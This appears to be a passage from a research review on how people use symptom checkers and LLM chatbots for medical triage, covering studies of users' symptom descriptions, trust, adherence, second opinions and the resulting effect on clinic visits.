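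Incident reports are more useful for showing how triage fails, and they can supply test cases. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) used cases that had gone to Sweden's health inspectorate because of mistakes in telephone triage. Seven physicians played the patients and entered each case into a symptom checker already used in Swedish primary care. Some of the researchers work for its maker, Platform24. These cases are hard in a way that textbook cases are not, but they favour the software in any comparison with people, because a human got every one of them wrong. A tool could do better on all of them and still do worse on the calls that nurses handled correctly.

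## Experiments on how people describe symptoms and use the advice

The physicians who entered the Swedish cases mistakenly left out symptoms or added ones that were not in the written case, and Ilicki and colleagues had to exclude many test runs as a result. People who feel ill have no written case to copy from and often do not know which details matter.

A tool's accuracy is therefore different from the accuracy of a person using it. Information can be lost when the person describes their symptoms, when the tool asks questions, when it gives advice and when the person interprets that advice. Tests on written cases mostly measure the advice, because a researcher supplies the description and reads the result.

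### Three chatbots and 1,298 people

To test the whole exchange between users and LLMs, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford recruited 1,298 UK adults to act as patients. Their study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. In one, the participant is a 20-year-old student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario included details about the person's life that were irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to work out what mattered. Participants then chose between self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E and an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors listed the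 conditions that counted as relevant.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 responses.

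The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares the models' responses to these scenarios with what they mentioned in conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while chatting with a participant | Chose the right triage level, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
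| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' own final answers were worse. In each chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right triage level. The control group did about as well on triage but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, the control group's rate would be about 47%.

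The large fall in accuracy, from about 95% to under 35%, was in naming conditions. One match was enough for an answer to count as correct, which favors longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was smaller for triage, where the models alone were right 56.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for participants in all four groups together. Users who copied the models' triage exactly would still have been wrong more than 40% of the time.

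The control group had access to the NHS website, so the study compared chatbots with an ordinary online search rather than with no help. With 600 responses per group, it could also have missed a difference of about five percentage points in triage accuracy.

Participants in every group tended to underestimate urgency. Most of the ten conditions need a clinician, which left more room for that kind of mistake. Chatbot users did not rate their cases as significantly more urgent than the control group did, so the study found no clear sign that chatbots push people towards health services. Bean and colleagues still want the effect on health services monitored as chatbot use grows.

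### Where the right answer disappeared

The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than they did alone, which suggests that users had not told them everything they needed. Users then left about half of the relevant suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than the chatbots at separating good suggestions from bad ones.

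Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. One person playing a patient with gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two people given the haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. Even without that decisive detail, the other person's symptoms were alarming enough that GPT-4o should not have advised rest.

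Some users narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause. One user held back information to test the chatbot's suggestions. Another trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models also made obvious mistakes, such as giving the Australian emergency number and part of an American phone number in the same conversation.

### Less detail for a chatbot than for a doctor

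Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues asked 500 people to write simulated reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), the reports written for a chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency. They were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6 for those written for a doctor.

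Those 27 characters could hold "and it came on suddenly", the detail missing from the Oxford headache conversation, or a polite greeting, which people may be more likely to write to a doctor. Length is therefore a weak measure, and the quality rating matters more. The university's account omits how the researchers scored quality and how far the score fell, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how many triage decisions it would change.

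Participants who had the symptoms at the time showed the same effect, so pretending to be ill does not fully explain it. Kunde suggests that people expect a machine to match them to a standard pattern and overlook what is particular to them, which psychologists call uniqueness neglect. Doubts about the software's ability and worries about privacy may also contribute. These explanations fit a 2024 finding by Reis that people trust medical advice less when they believe AI was involved, but the university offers them only as likely reasons.

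The effect should matter most for chatbots, which start from whatever the user types. A symptom checker that asks set questions can make up for a first message with little detail, but only if people answer the questions consistently.

### One case, three people, different advice

Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, paid laypeople to enter the same 114 written cases into Healthily. One group of three testers chose for themselves what to enter. A second group was given each case's opening complaint in plain English. A third group also received the opening complaints and was told to deny any symptom the case did not mention.

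| Instructions | Cases in which all three testers got the same triage advice | Agreement on triage (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 114 | 0.51 |
| Opening complaint supplied | 68 of 114 | 0.66 |
| Opening complaint supplied, unlisted symptoms denied | 73 of 114 | 0.71 |

The three testers without instructions all chose different opening complaints in 53 of the 114 cases, even when the researchers counted synonyms as the same. When they repeated the cases about six months later, each of them got the same triage advice as before in only 50% to 60% of cases, though updates to Healthily may explain some of the changes.

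Giving testers strict instructions made the results more consistent but did not significantly improve accuracy in identifying the likely condition. In the group with the strictest instructions, Healthily put the right condition first in 44% of cases for one tester and 57% for another, so a study with only one of them could have reported either figure for the same software.

Some of the disagreement comes from the method. Healthily required users with a cough to say whether it was dry or productive, and testers had to guess if the written case left this out, though a real patient would know. But other problems would affect patients too. In a small test of three symptom checkers (Healthily, Ada and Infermedica's), a tester entered 51 complaints in several wordings, such as different phrases for stomach pain. Each tool got two points for recognising a complaint, one for a broader category and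 none for a wrong match. The three tools earned between 53% and 68% of the possible points. Meczner and colleagues, who worked for Healthily, did not say which tool got which score.

Who enters the symptoms can change a study's conclusion. When two students entered the Reddit cases for Kopka and colleagues, their results agreed only moderately. With one student's entries, symptom checkers appeared more inclined to over-triage these realistic cases than the older textbook cases, and with the other's they appeared less inclined.

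### Questions that come after the advice

Clinicians make up for a poor description by asking questions. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study of 80 outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the interview matched the final diagnosis for 66 patients. They then tested whether chatbots ask such questions before giving advice.

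The team, which shares members with the CARE-Bench team, wrote four cases that begin with a short message and reveal the danger later. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, then in later messages mentions insulin-treated diabetes, a skipped dose and strange breathing, which together suggest ketoacidosis. In July 2026 the researchers ran each case once on OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose to approximate the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

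In 9 of the 12 first replies, the chatbot gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or regular medicines. All three gave a patient with calf pain advice for a pulled muscle before asking about the risk of a blood clot. Chest pain was the only case in which all three began with emergency warnings and questions.

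The models responded to danger once the patient stated it, and corrected 8 of 9 unsafe plans, such as sleeping off the symptoms. Their weak point is information that patients don't think to mention. Many replies asked questions but gave advice in the same message, without waiting for the answers, as ChatGPT did in its reply about dizziness.

### Newer models and simulated patients

The Oxford participants used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but do not know whether people using them would do better. There is reason to doubt it, because the three models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. Models sometimes scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using them scored below 20%.

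A Chinese trial has since tested slightly newer models with people. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, it ran from April to July 2025 with a target of 6,360 participants. Each participant read one of 48 cases, guessed the cause and the level of care needed, then used either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine and answered again. The trial also compares people using the model with the model alone and with 33 physicians, so it can measure how much accuracy is lost when people use the model rather than it answering alone.

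Hua and colleagues tested much newer models, but with scripted patients and with another language model playing the patient. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, triage accuracy rose to 57.3%, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong. The simulated patients' scores were only weakly related to real participants' triage scores and unrelated to how often real people named a relevant condition. Fraile Navarro and colleagues called for a test with scripted replies, which would be useful but could not replace a test with people.

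### Better with Ada, but not as good as Ada

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the same people before and after they saw advice, whereas the Oxford study compared different groups. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany each read one of 27 descriptions written by real patients and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT and chose again. The table shows how many chose correctly.

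| Correct level for the case | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Non-emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada alone was right in 19 of the 27 cases (70%), so its users closed about two-thirds of the gap between their own initial accuracy and Ada's. Most of the gain came from self-care cases, in which people had nearly always wanted to see a doctor. After reading ChatGPT's advice, participants recognised only half as many self-care cases as before. The improvement on emergencies could be due to chance because, judging by the percentages, only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case.

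After seeing Ada's advice, 16% of participants switched to less urgent care and 11% to more urgent care. After seeing ChatGPT's, 4% switched to less urgent care and 13% to more urgent care. A health service that wants fewer unnecessary visits would prefer Ada's results, although participants were deciding about somebody else's symptoms and the ChatGPT version is now more than two years old.

The published figures on how people responded to right and wrong advice are inconsistent. They include 170 people who were wrong at first and then got correct advice from Ada, but if 53.2% of the 301 people in that group were right at first, only about 141 were wrong. The figures should be checked before anyone relies on them.

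The trial also left out the steps at which the Oxford participants lost information. Three members of the research team entered the cases into Ada separately, the team used the majority result, and participants saw only the result screen. Ordinary users, who have to describe the problem themselves, might gain less.

In a separate part of the study, 24 people used the tools themselves while thinking aloud. People who felt sure of their own judgement said they would not look anything up. Others used the tool to gather and sort information but made the final decision themselves. If the advice contradicted their view or listed too many possible causes, some chose more urgent care to end the uncertainty. One participant had been fairly sure that the problem was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Confusing advice can therefore increase demand for care, even if it does not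 tell people to see a doctor.

### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

The most obvious remedy is to make the chatbot ask questions before it gives advice. Hua and colleagues gave the models a short instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency, correct unsafe plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. Premature home-care advice fell from 9 of 12 first replies to none, and 10 of 12 conversations included a summary, up from none. But the instruction did not ensure that the models asked the right questions. Only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply.

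Symptom checkers also depend on users answering their questions. In an early round of a Google study, *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that only one of ten participants directly answered a chatbot's questions when they appeared inside long replies. Some had not noticed the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider". Another prototype asked only questions for at least four turns before giving its answer. All ten participants who tried it answered its questions, and eight preferred it to a version that gave its answer immediately.

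Sayres and colleagues built a chatbot that showed its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a blinded test with 130 people, who brought their own health questions and used both chatbots in random order. The new chatbot asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, against 8% for Gemini. Participants found the new chatbot more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference for which to use in future.

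The study by Sayres and colleagues is good evidence that people will accept being asked questions, but it doesn't show that the questions improve triage, because it measured satisfaction and people can be satisfied with wrong advice. The two-column layout may also explain some of the difference in satisfaction. Sayres and colleagues cite other work in which telling language models to ask clarifying questions made their performance worse.

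The Würzburg team suggests showing users examples of good symptom descriptions and programming the software to ask for missing details. Its university reports no test of either idea. Meczner's experiment comes closest to testing the first, because testers were more consistent when given a clear opening complaint. But three doctors had chosen those complaints from the written cases, and people at home have no one to do this for them. A general example might prompt someone to mention when a pain began, or it might lead them to copy symptoms they do not have.

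For the last step, in which the user decides what to do, Kopka and colleagues suggest that tools explain their reasoning and refer uncertain users to a hotline. Germany's Patienten-Navi at first asked all users to phone afterwards. A hotline can catch misunderstandings, but it brings back some of the staff work that online triage is supposed to save.

### The limits of acting ill

Almost all the participants in these experiments acted out somebody else's illness or judged it from a description, so their own health did not depend on the answer. Kopka's participants earned €0.53 for about four minutes' work, plus €0.06 if their final decision was right.

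Experiments in which participants act out a written case could underestimate how well patients describe symptoms and use the advice. A participant may not mention that a headache started suddenly because they overlooked that line of the case, whereas a patient would remember it. Patients also have more reason to keep asking questions. But the experiments could also overestimate how well patients do, since someone who is frightened or vomiting may not read a long reply to the end.

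Two of the studies partly avoid this problem. Some of the Würzburg participants had the symptoms they described, and Google's participants brought their own health questions, though the researchers told them not to act on the answers. Neither study tracked what people did next. Bean and colleagues used invented scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and they recommend more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in scenarios like theirs.

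## Trust, adherence and second opinions

People who use a symptom checker still have to decide whether to trust its advice. Someone with a sore throat who reads that it should clear up at home may accept that, or may ring the GP to make sure. If they ring, they have spent several minutes answering questions and the practice still has to handle the call.

One concern about second opinions is that users who don't believe the tool will also ask a clinician, so the tool adds a step without saving a visit. A stronger version of this concern is that distrust creates extra visits. That happens only when a patient would otherwise have stayed at home but was, for example, frightened by the tool's list of possible diseases.

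Distrust takes up clinicians' time only when the tool has recommended something less than seeing a clinician. If it recommends a doctor and the user doesn't believe it, the user may stay at home, and the practice has one fewer patient.

### The 2021 experiment on explanations

In an experiment published in 2021, University of Oxford researchers studied which explanations make laypeople trust a symptom checker. They argued that health services can save clinicians' time only if people with minor problems follow the tool's advice, and that people follow advice they trust. A poor explanation could put people off symptom checkers, make them anxious or send them to a clinician for a second opinion, and any of these would add to the load on health services. The researchers had no data on second opinions, so the idea that poor explanations lead people to seek them was a plausible assumption.

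Researchers randomly assigned 750 healthy UK residents to watch one of eight versions of a three-minute video. In each, a chatbot questioned a patient with head pain and then named either migraine, which most people know, or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head that needs urgent treatment. The chatbot gave one of three kinds of explanation or none. The first two were the kinds the researchers had found in ten commercial symptom checkers. They based the third on the theory that people who ask "why?" usually want to know why they got this answer rather than another.

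| Explanation | Migraine | Temporal arteritis | P value for the difference in trust between the diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms that counted most | Slow-onset headache, nausea | Severe pain at the temples, painful scalp and jaw | 0.001 |
| Similar patients | 8,217 people with these symptoms had migraine | 8,217 people with these symptoms had temporal arteritis | 0.049 |
| What would have changed the answer | Without nausea, a tension headache | Without scalp and jaw pain, a migraine | 0.053 |
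| None | – | – | 0.006 |

Within each disease, the kind of explanation made no statistically significant difference to trust (P = 0.65 for migraine and 0.09 for temporal arteritis, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The disease mattered more, though not always in the same direction. When the chatbot named the deciding symptoms, participants trusted the diagnosis of temporal arteritis slightly more than that of migraine. When it gave no explanation, they found the migraine diagnosis easier to understand.

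The researchers think people judge an explanation against the diseases they already know. Many familiar illnesses cause a headache and nausea, but few cause a painful scalp and jaw, so the arteritis explanation leaves fewer alternatives to worry about. This interpretation is reasonable, but the data are rather weak because the eight groups averaged fewer than 100 people each.

Only 57.5% of those who watched a migraine video agreed that the patient should follow the advice, compared with 71.2% for temporal arteritis, where the advice was to see a GP urgently. The answers do not show whether the others wanted more care or less. Of the 195 people who left a comment, 59 (8% of all participants) feared that the chatbot had missed a more serious disease. People with this fear seem the most likely to ask a doctor as well. The researchers recommend that symptom checkers show that they have considered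 the other diseases a user has in mind. They did not test this, and their participants were watching someone else's consultation. Two of the researchers had worked for Babylon Health, which developed a symptom checker, and held share options in it.

### Trust and adherence among British users

Users' own reports suggest fairly high trust in symptom checkers. *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom* (El-Osta, Riboli-Sasco and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 634 adults in February and March 2024. It found that 57.3% trusted the information that symptom checkers gave, 63.0% trusted the suggested diagnosis and 79.2% trusted the triage advice. At least 16% therefore trusted the triage advice but not the diagnosis.

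Of the respondents, 75.9% agreed that symptom checkers were not yet safe enough to rely on alone, so more than half must have held this view while also trusting the triage advice. These users might check with a doctor as an ordinary precaution.

Of the respondents who had received a recommendation, 27.7% said they always followed such advice, 59.8% most of the time and 12.3% rarely. The tools had directed 79.7% of these people to a health professional, so much of the ignored advice was probably advice to get care. The 12.3% is therefore not a rate of second opinions.

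Only the remaining fifth, the roughly 86 people told to stay at home, could have sought the kind of second opinion that worries health services, which is seeing a doctor against the tool's advice. If 12.3% of them did, that would be about 11 people. If the others followed their advice at the rate the survey reports, about 295 people would have seen a professional because the tool told them to. These figures are rough because the survey did not split adherence by type of advice. But even if all 86 had seen a doctor, they would be far fewer than the estimated 295 who sought care on the tool's advice.

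Some of the people who most distrust symptom checkers never use them. Of the 91 respondents who had never used a symptom checker, 24% did not trust them and 45% preferred to consult a professional directly. Such people add no demand through second opinions, but they would have to use a symptom checker if a health service made it the compulsory first step.

El-Osta and colleagues used a convenience sample, recruiting most respondents through a paid online panel and others through their own contacts. Of the respondents, 71.5% had a degree and only 3% were over 65. People who like symptom checkers may also have been more willing to answer questions about them. The survey counted Healthline, a website of health articles, as a symptom checker, and 22% of respondents had used it. NHS 111, which 78.6% had used, is a phone service as well as a website, so some people may have been rating a conversation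 with an adviser. The figures for trust and adherence are therefore probably too high for symptom checkers in general.

### Intentions after advice from Buoy

In an American survey in early 2019, researchers questioned 2,437 users of the symptom checker Buoy Health as soon as they had received its advice. The table shows how many intended to follow it among those told to stay at home and those told to get care.

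| Buoy's main advice | Users | Intended to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and watch | 283 | 88% |
| Treat it yourself | 385 | 88% |
| Phone call or visit within 3 days | 107 | 76% |
| Primary care doctor within 2 weeks | 688 | 71% |
| Primary care doctor within 1–2 days | 336 | 61% |
| Visit the same day | 87 | 77% |

People whom Buoy told to stay at home had the strongest intentions to follow its advice, whereas they should have had the weakest if distrust mainly led people to seek more care than the tool advised. Of the 668 people told to stay at home, 80 did not clearly intend to do so, and some of those may have been undecided. People told to see a doctor soon doubted the advice most often.

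About 65% of users also intended to discuss Buoy's information with a doctor or other professional. Users who were more confident in Buoy were more likely to intend this (odds ratio 1.54). This is the opposite of what the second-opinion concern predicts, but it is weak evidence against that concern because Buoy had told about 65% of the users in the table to contact a clinician, and someone who believes that advice will naturally mention it at the appointment. The survey did not show how many of those told to stay at home planned to discuss Buoy's information with a doctor.

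The respondents were also only about 8% of the eligible users. The researchers excluded people with serious or chronic conditions and anyone Buoy had sent to emergency care. Most people find it easy to plan to do nothing on the day they are told they can, but a week of pain may change their minds.

### The AI label and the persuasive answer

Experiments on trust seem to contradict one another. In some, people rate advice lower because it comes from AI, while in another they abandon their own judgement as soon as an app gives different advice.

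*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports the best-known evidence of distrust, from two experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and received a written answer. Everyone read the same answers, but one group believed that a doctor had written them, another that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor and AI had worked together.

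Participants rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved, though just as easy to understand. In the second experiment, whose 1,230 participants were representative of the UK in age, gender and ethnicity, they were also less willing to follow the advice. The difference was small, at least 0.31 standard deviations. This means that a random reader of the "doctor" version would be more willing to follow the advice than a random reader of the "AI" version roughly 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Telling participants that a doctor was involved as well as AI did not remove these differences.

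The label did not discourage interest in the service. At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, and 18.5% of the AI group did so, against 19.3% of the doctor group. None of the four questions was about how urgently to seek care, so the experiments show a general preference for doctors but not how people respond to triage.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In a scenario about someone with chest discomfort, half of the participants read the advice most people would expect, to get emergency care immediately. The other half read that a heart attack was unlikely and that the person should treat acid reflux.

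Participants found the nurse's advice more credible than the same advice from either AI source. But whether the advice matched their expectations mattered about as much as the source, and sometimes more, especially in the chest pain scenario. This suggests that people find it hard to believe reassuring advice about an alarming symptom, whoever gives it. A symptom checker can save visits only if people believe this kind of advice. A nurse on a phone line would have the same problem to a lesser degree.

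Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of medicine thought the AI nurse more competent, and the human nurse less competent, than other participants did. Someone who distrusts doctors is unlikely to ask one to check a chatbot's advice. Distrust of the tool therefore increases demand for second opinions from clinicians, while distrust of clinicians reduces it, and a survey with questions only about AI will miss the second effect.

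### How easily people change their minds

The strongest evidence that symptom checkers persuade people is a randomised trial with 494 Americans, reported by Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022) in *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*. Participants were given a description of a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes, a typical case of athlete's foot. They decided whether he needed a health professional or could look after himself, and said how sure they were. They then saw the result screen of a made-up symptom checker, which always contradicted them, and decided again.

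Of the 494 participants, 384 (77.7%) switched to the app's advice. Even among the 34 who had been 100% certain, 19 (56%) switched, though with so few people the true share could be from about 40% to 71%. A picture of a doctor or an AI icon on the screen made no significant difference to how many followed the advice.

The app was about equally persuasive whether it advised self-care or suggested psoriasis. After it advised self-care, 149 (80%) of the 187 people who first wanted the man to see a professional accepted that he could manage at home. After it suggested psoriasis, 235 (77%) of the 307 who first thought he could manage at home decided that he should see a professional. The 38 people who still wanted a professional after the app advised self-care are the closest this trial comes to people seeking a second opinion. The 235 who switched to professional care would have made unnecessary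 visits because they trusted the app.

These are high rates for a harmless illness, and they probably would not carry over to chest pain. Kopka and colleagues chose this case because laypeople were about equally split on it, and a visit to a doctor would not have been unreasonable. Participants also earned a small bonus if their final answer was correct, which gave them a reason to defer to an app that seemed accurate. They were deciding for an invented patient and did not have to make the appointment. Kopka and colleagues cite studies in which users complied much less often. In one, only a minority of people whom a symptom checker sent to an emergency department went there.

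The trial and the label experiments made different comparisons, which reduces the apparent conflict between them. Reis and colleagues asked people to rate advice from AI against advice from a doctor, and people preferred the doctor. Kopka's participants had only the app and their own opinion, and most preferred the app. A patient at home on a Saturday evening is closer to the position of Kopka's participants, but the comparison with a doctor becomes relevant again when the surgery opens on Monday morning.

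The two lines of research also lead to different advice for developers. Reis and colleagues want ways to counteract what they call an anti-AI bias, and the Oxford researchers want explanations that make people trust the tool enough to follow it. Kopka and colleagues think initial trust is very high and that developers should help users judge when to rely on the advice. Helping users judge is the safer aim while symptom checkers still miss emergencies. If a tool wrongly tells someone with a serious illness to stay at home, they are right to distrust it and ring a doctor, and the resulting visit is not wasted.

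### Anxiety and the doctor's authority

A symptom checker could also create visits by making people anxious, or make visits harder by setting patients against their doctors. *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested both possibilities at two emergency departments and an out-of-hours practice in Berlin. The trial enrolled 442 walk-in patients with less urgent complaints. Half used Ada before seeing the doctor, and the other half had usual care.

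Average anxiety among Ada's users fell by 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which was not a significant change. Anxiety rose in 70 of 199 patients (35%), but by more than 5 points in only 36 (18%). It fell by more than 5 points in 52 (26%). After the consultation, 20.8% of patients who used Ada and 20.4% of those who did not were more anxious than they had been at the start.

The trial measured trust in the doctor indirectly, by asking doctors whether the patient had questioned their authority. They reported this for 2 of 188 patients who had used Ada and 4 of 184 who had not. Patients' satisfaction with the interaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, at 78.5 and 80.8 points out of 100, and the data rule out all but a modest harm. In the Ada group, 40% of patients thought the app had improved the interaction and 2% thought it had made it worse, but the comparison between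 the groups did not confirm any improvement.

This is good evidence that Ada does not spoil a consultation. Doctors were also about equally satisfied with the time to diagnosis and the length of the patient's stay in both groups, so a patient who arrives with an app's opinion does not seem to take up much more of their time. Any burden from second opinions would therefore come from the visits themselves.

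The trial cannot show whether Ada would have sent more people to the doctor, because every patient was already waiting to see one. An increase in anxiety that makes no difference in a waiting room could be enough to make someone at home call a doctor. The patients were also fairly young (median age 33), and about two in five doctors never looked at Ada's report.

### Chatbot users who saw a clinician, and those who stayed away

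Several surveys from late 2025 and 2026 asked people what they did after consulting a chatbot. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) covers 2,093 UK adults. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a poll of more than 5,500 Americans by Gallup and West Health. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults. The insurer Aviva, which sells private health cover and has a commercial interest in the subject, commissioned a poll of 2,000 UK adults for Aviva's *Where do people turn to for health advice?*

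| Survey | People asked | Used care as well | Stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, March 2026 | Chatbot users | 36% asked a chatbot in addition to contacting the NHS | 21% asked one instead |
| UK, March 2026 | Those who had used a chatbot for health | – | 21% had decided against seeking care because of something it said |
| US, October–December 2025 | Recent users of AI for health | 59% used it for research before a visit | 14% skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of its advice |
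| US, February–March 2026 | Users of AI for physical health | 58% later followed up with a clinician | – |
| UK, April 2026 (insurer's poll) | Users of AI for health | Nearly half saw a professional afterwards | – |

In all the surveys, more people used chatbots alongside professional care than in place of it. This does not show that chatbots caused the visits, because people who used AI for research before seeing a doctor may have already booked the appointment. In KFF's poll, 41% of users said a major reason for using AI was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. The figures for people who used a chatbot instead of seeking care are stronger evidence of an effect, especially where the question named the chatbot's advice as the cause, but they rely on people's memories of why they did not seek care.

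Young people who use AI for health advice are less likely than users overall to follow up with a doctor. In KFF's poll, 36% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health advice, and 21% of the age group had used it and not followed up with a doctor. So more than half of the young users did not see a doctor, while a majority of users of all ages did. Young users were also much more likely to lack a regular provider or the money for a visit, so they may have stayed away for reasons that had little to do with the chatbot's answer.

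Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million American adults skipped a visit, but their own percentages work out to about 9 million (14% of the quarter of adults who have ever used AI for health). The percentage is the better figure to use.

Trust explains little of this behaviour. In the Gallup poll, a third of recent users trusted AI health information, a third distrusted it and a third did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. Of every 100 users, 14 skipped a visit, so at least 10 of them did so without strongly trusting the advice. Someone who only weakly believes that a rash is harmless may still skip a visit if it would be expensive or the wait would be long.

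Nearly half of Aviva's respondents said they would trust AI's answer about new symptoms, and more than a third of that group would do more research to be sure. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount. That falls between the 63.0% who trusted a symptom checker's suggested diagnosis and the 79.2% who trusted its triage advice in the survey by El-Osta and colleagues. In a later poll, KFF found that few users of AI or social media checked health information with a doctor or another source. This may be consistent with the 58% who followed up, since a person can see a doctor after using AI without asking about what it said.

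### Visits that distrust does not explain

Health records do not show why a patient made a visit after using a symptom checker. The most common reason may be that the tool recommended it. In the King's College London survey, 76% of those who had used a chatbot for health advice said it had at some point encouraged them to seek professional help. A visit made on the tool's recommendation is adherence, even if a clinician later finds that the patient did not need it.

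Persisting symptoms are another reason. Self-care advice often tells patients to see a doctor if the problem gets worse or does not go away, so someone who makes an appointment a week later is also following the advice. In the Buoy survey, 34% of users turned to the tool because their symptoms persisted. These people have already tried waiting, and more advice to wait may not convince them, even from a tool they trust.

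Others need something that software cannot provide, as did about a third of the patients advised to stay at home by the Canadian prototype. A patient with a urinary infection may trust the advice completely and still need to get antibiotics from someone.

Some people also use these tools for a second opinion after seeing a clinician. Among Buoy's users, 9% were not confident that a clinician had given them the right diagnosis. In the Gallup poll, 56% of recent users had used AI for research after a visit, and 21% had used it because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. The answer could lead a patient to book another appointment or make one unnecessary. Surveys that ask only whether someone "saw a professional" would count the visit but not show whether it came before or after the person used the tool.

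### No direct measure by level of trust

None of these studies measured how much people trusted a tool's advice and then counted how many of them saw a clinician to check it. The Oxford experiment measured trust but not visits. KFF and Aviva asked about both, but did not report how many people who distrusted AI then saw a doctor. El-Osta and colleagues asked how often people followed advice, but not what they did when they ignored it. The Buoy survey came closest by linking confidence to the intention to talk to a professional, but it did not separate checking the advice from following it.

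A study could fill this gap by asking users how much they trust the advice as soon as they see it, then contacting them two weeks later to ask whether they had seen a clinician and why. It would need to report results separately for people told to stay at home and compare them with similar people without a symptom checker, since some would have seen a clinician anyway. The Buoy researchers sent a second survey after two weeks to users who had left an email address, but their paper reports only the first.

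## Effects on the number and type of visits

People may make extra visits because they distrust a symptom checker, or because they trust its advice to see a clinician they would not otherwise have contacted.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 1,000 people use a symptom checker and that 600 of them would have seen a clinician anyway. The tool advises a share *a* of users to get care, and a share *c* of those people go. It tells everyone else to look after themselves, and a share *s* of them see a clinician for a second opinion. The number of visits is then

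1,000 × [*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *s*].

These are the results for some invented values:

| Advised to get care (*a*) | Go when advised (*c*) | Seek a second opinion (*s*) | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 0% | 560 |
| 70% | 80% | 13.3% | 600 |
| 70% | 70% | 20% | 550 |
| 92% | 80% | 0% | 736 |
| 92% | 80% | 100% | 816 |
| 92% | 65% | 0% | 598 |

If the tool advises 700 of 1,000 users to get care and the other 300 all stay at home, there are 40 fewer visits than the 600 expected without the tool. If more than about 13% of those 300 see a clinician anyway, the tool increases the number of visits.

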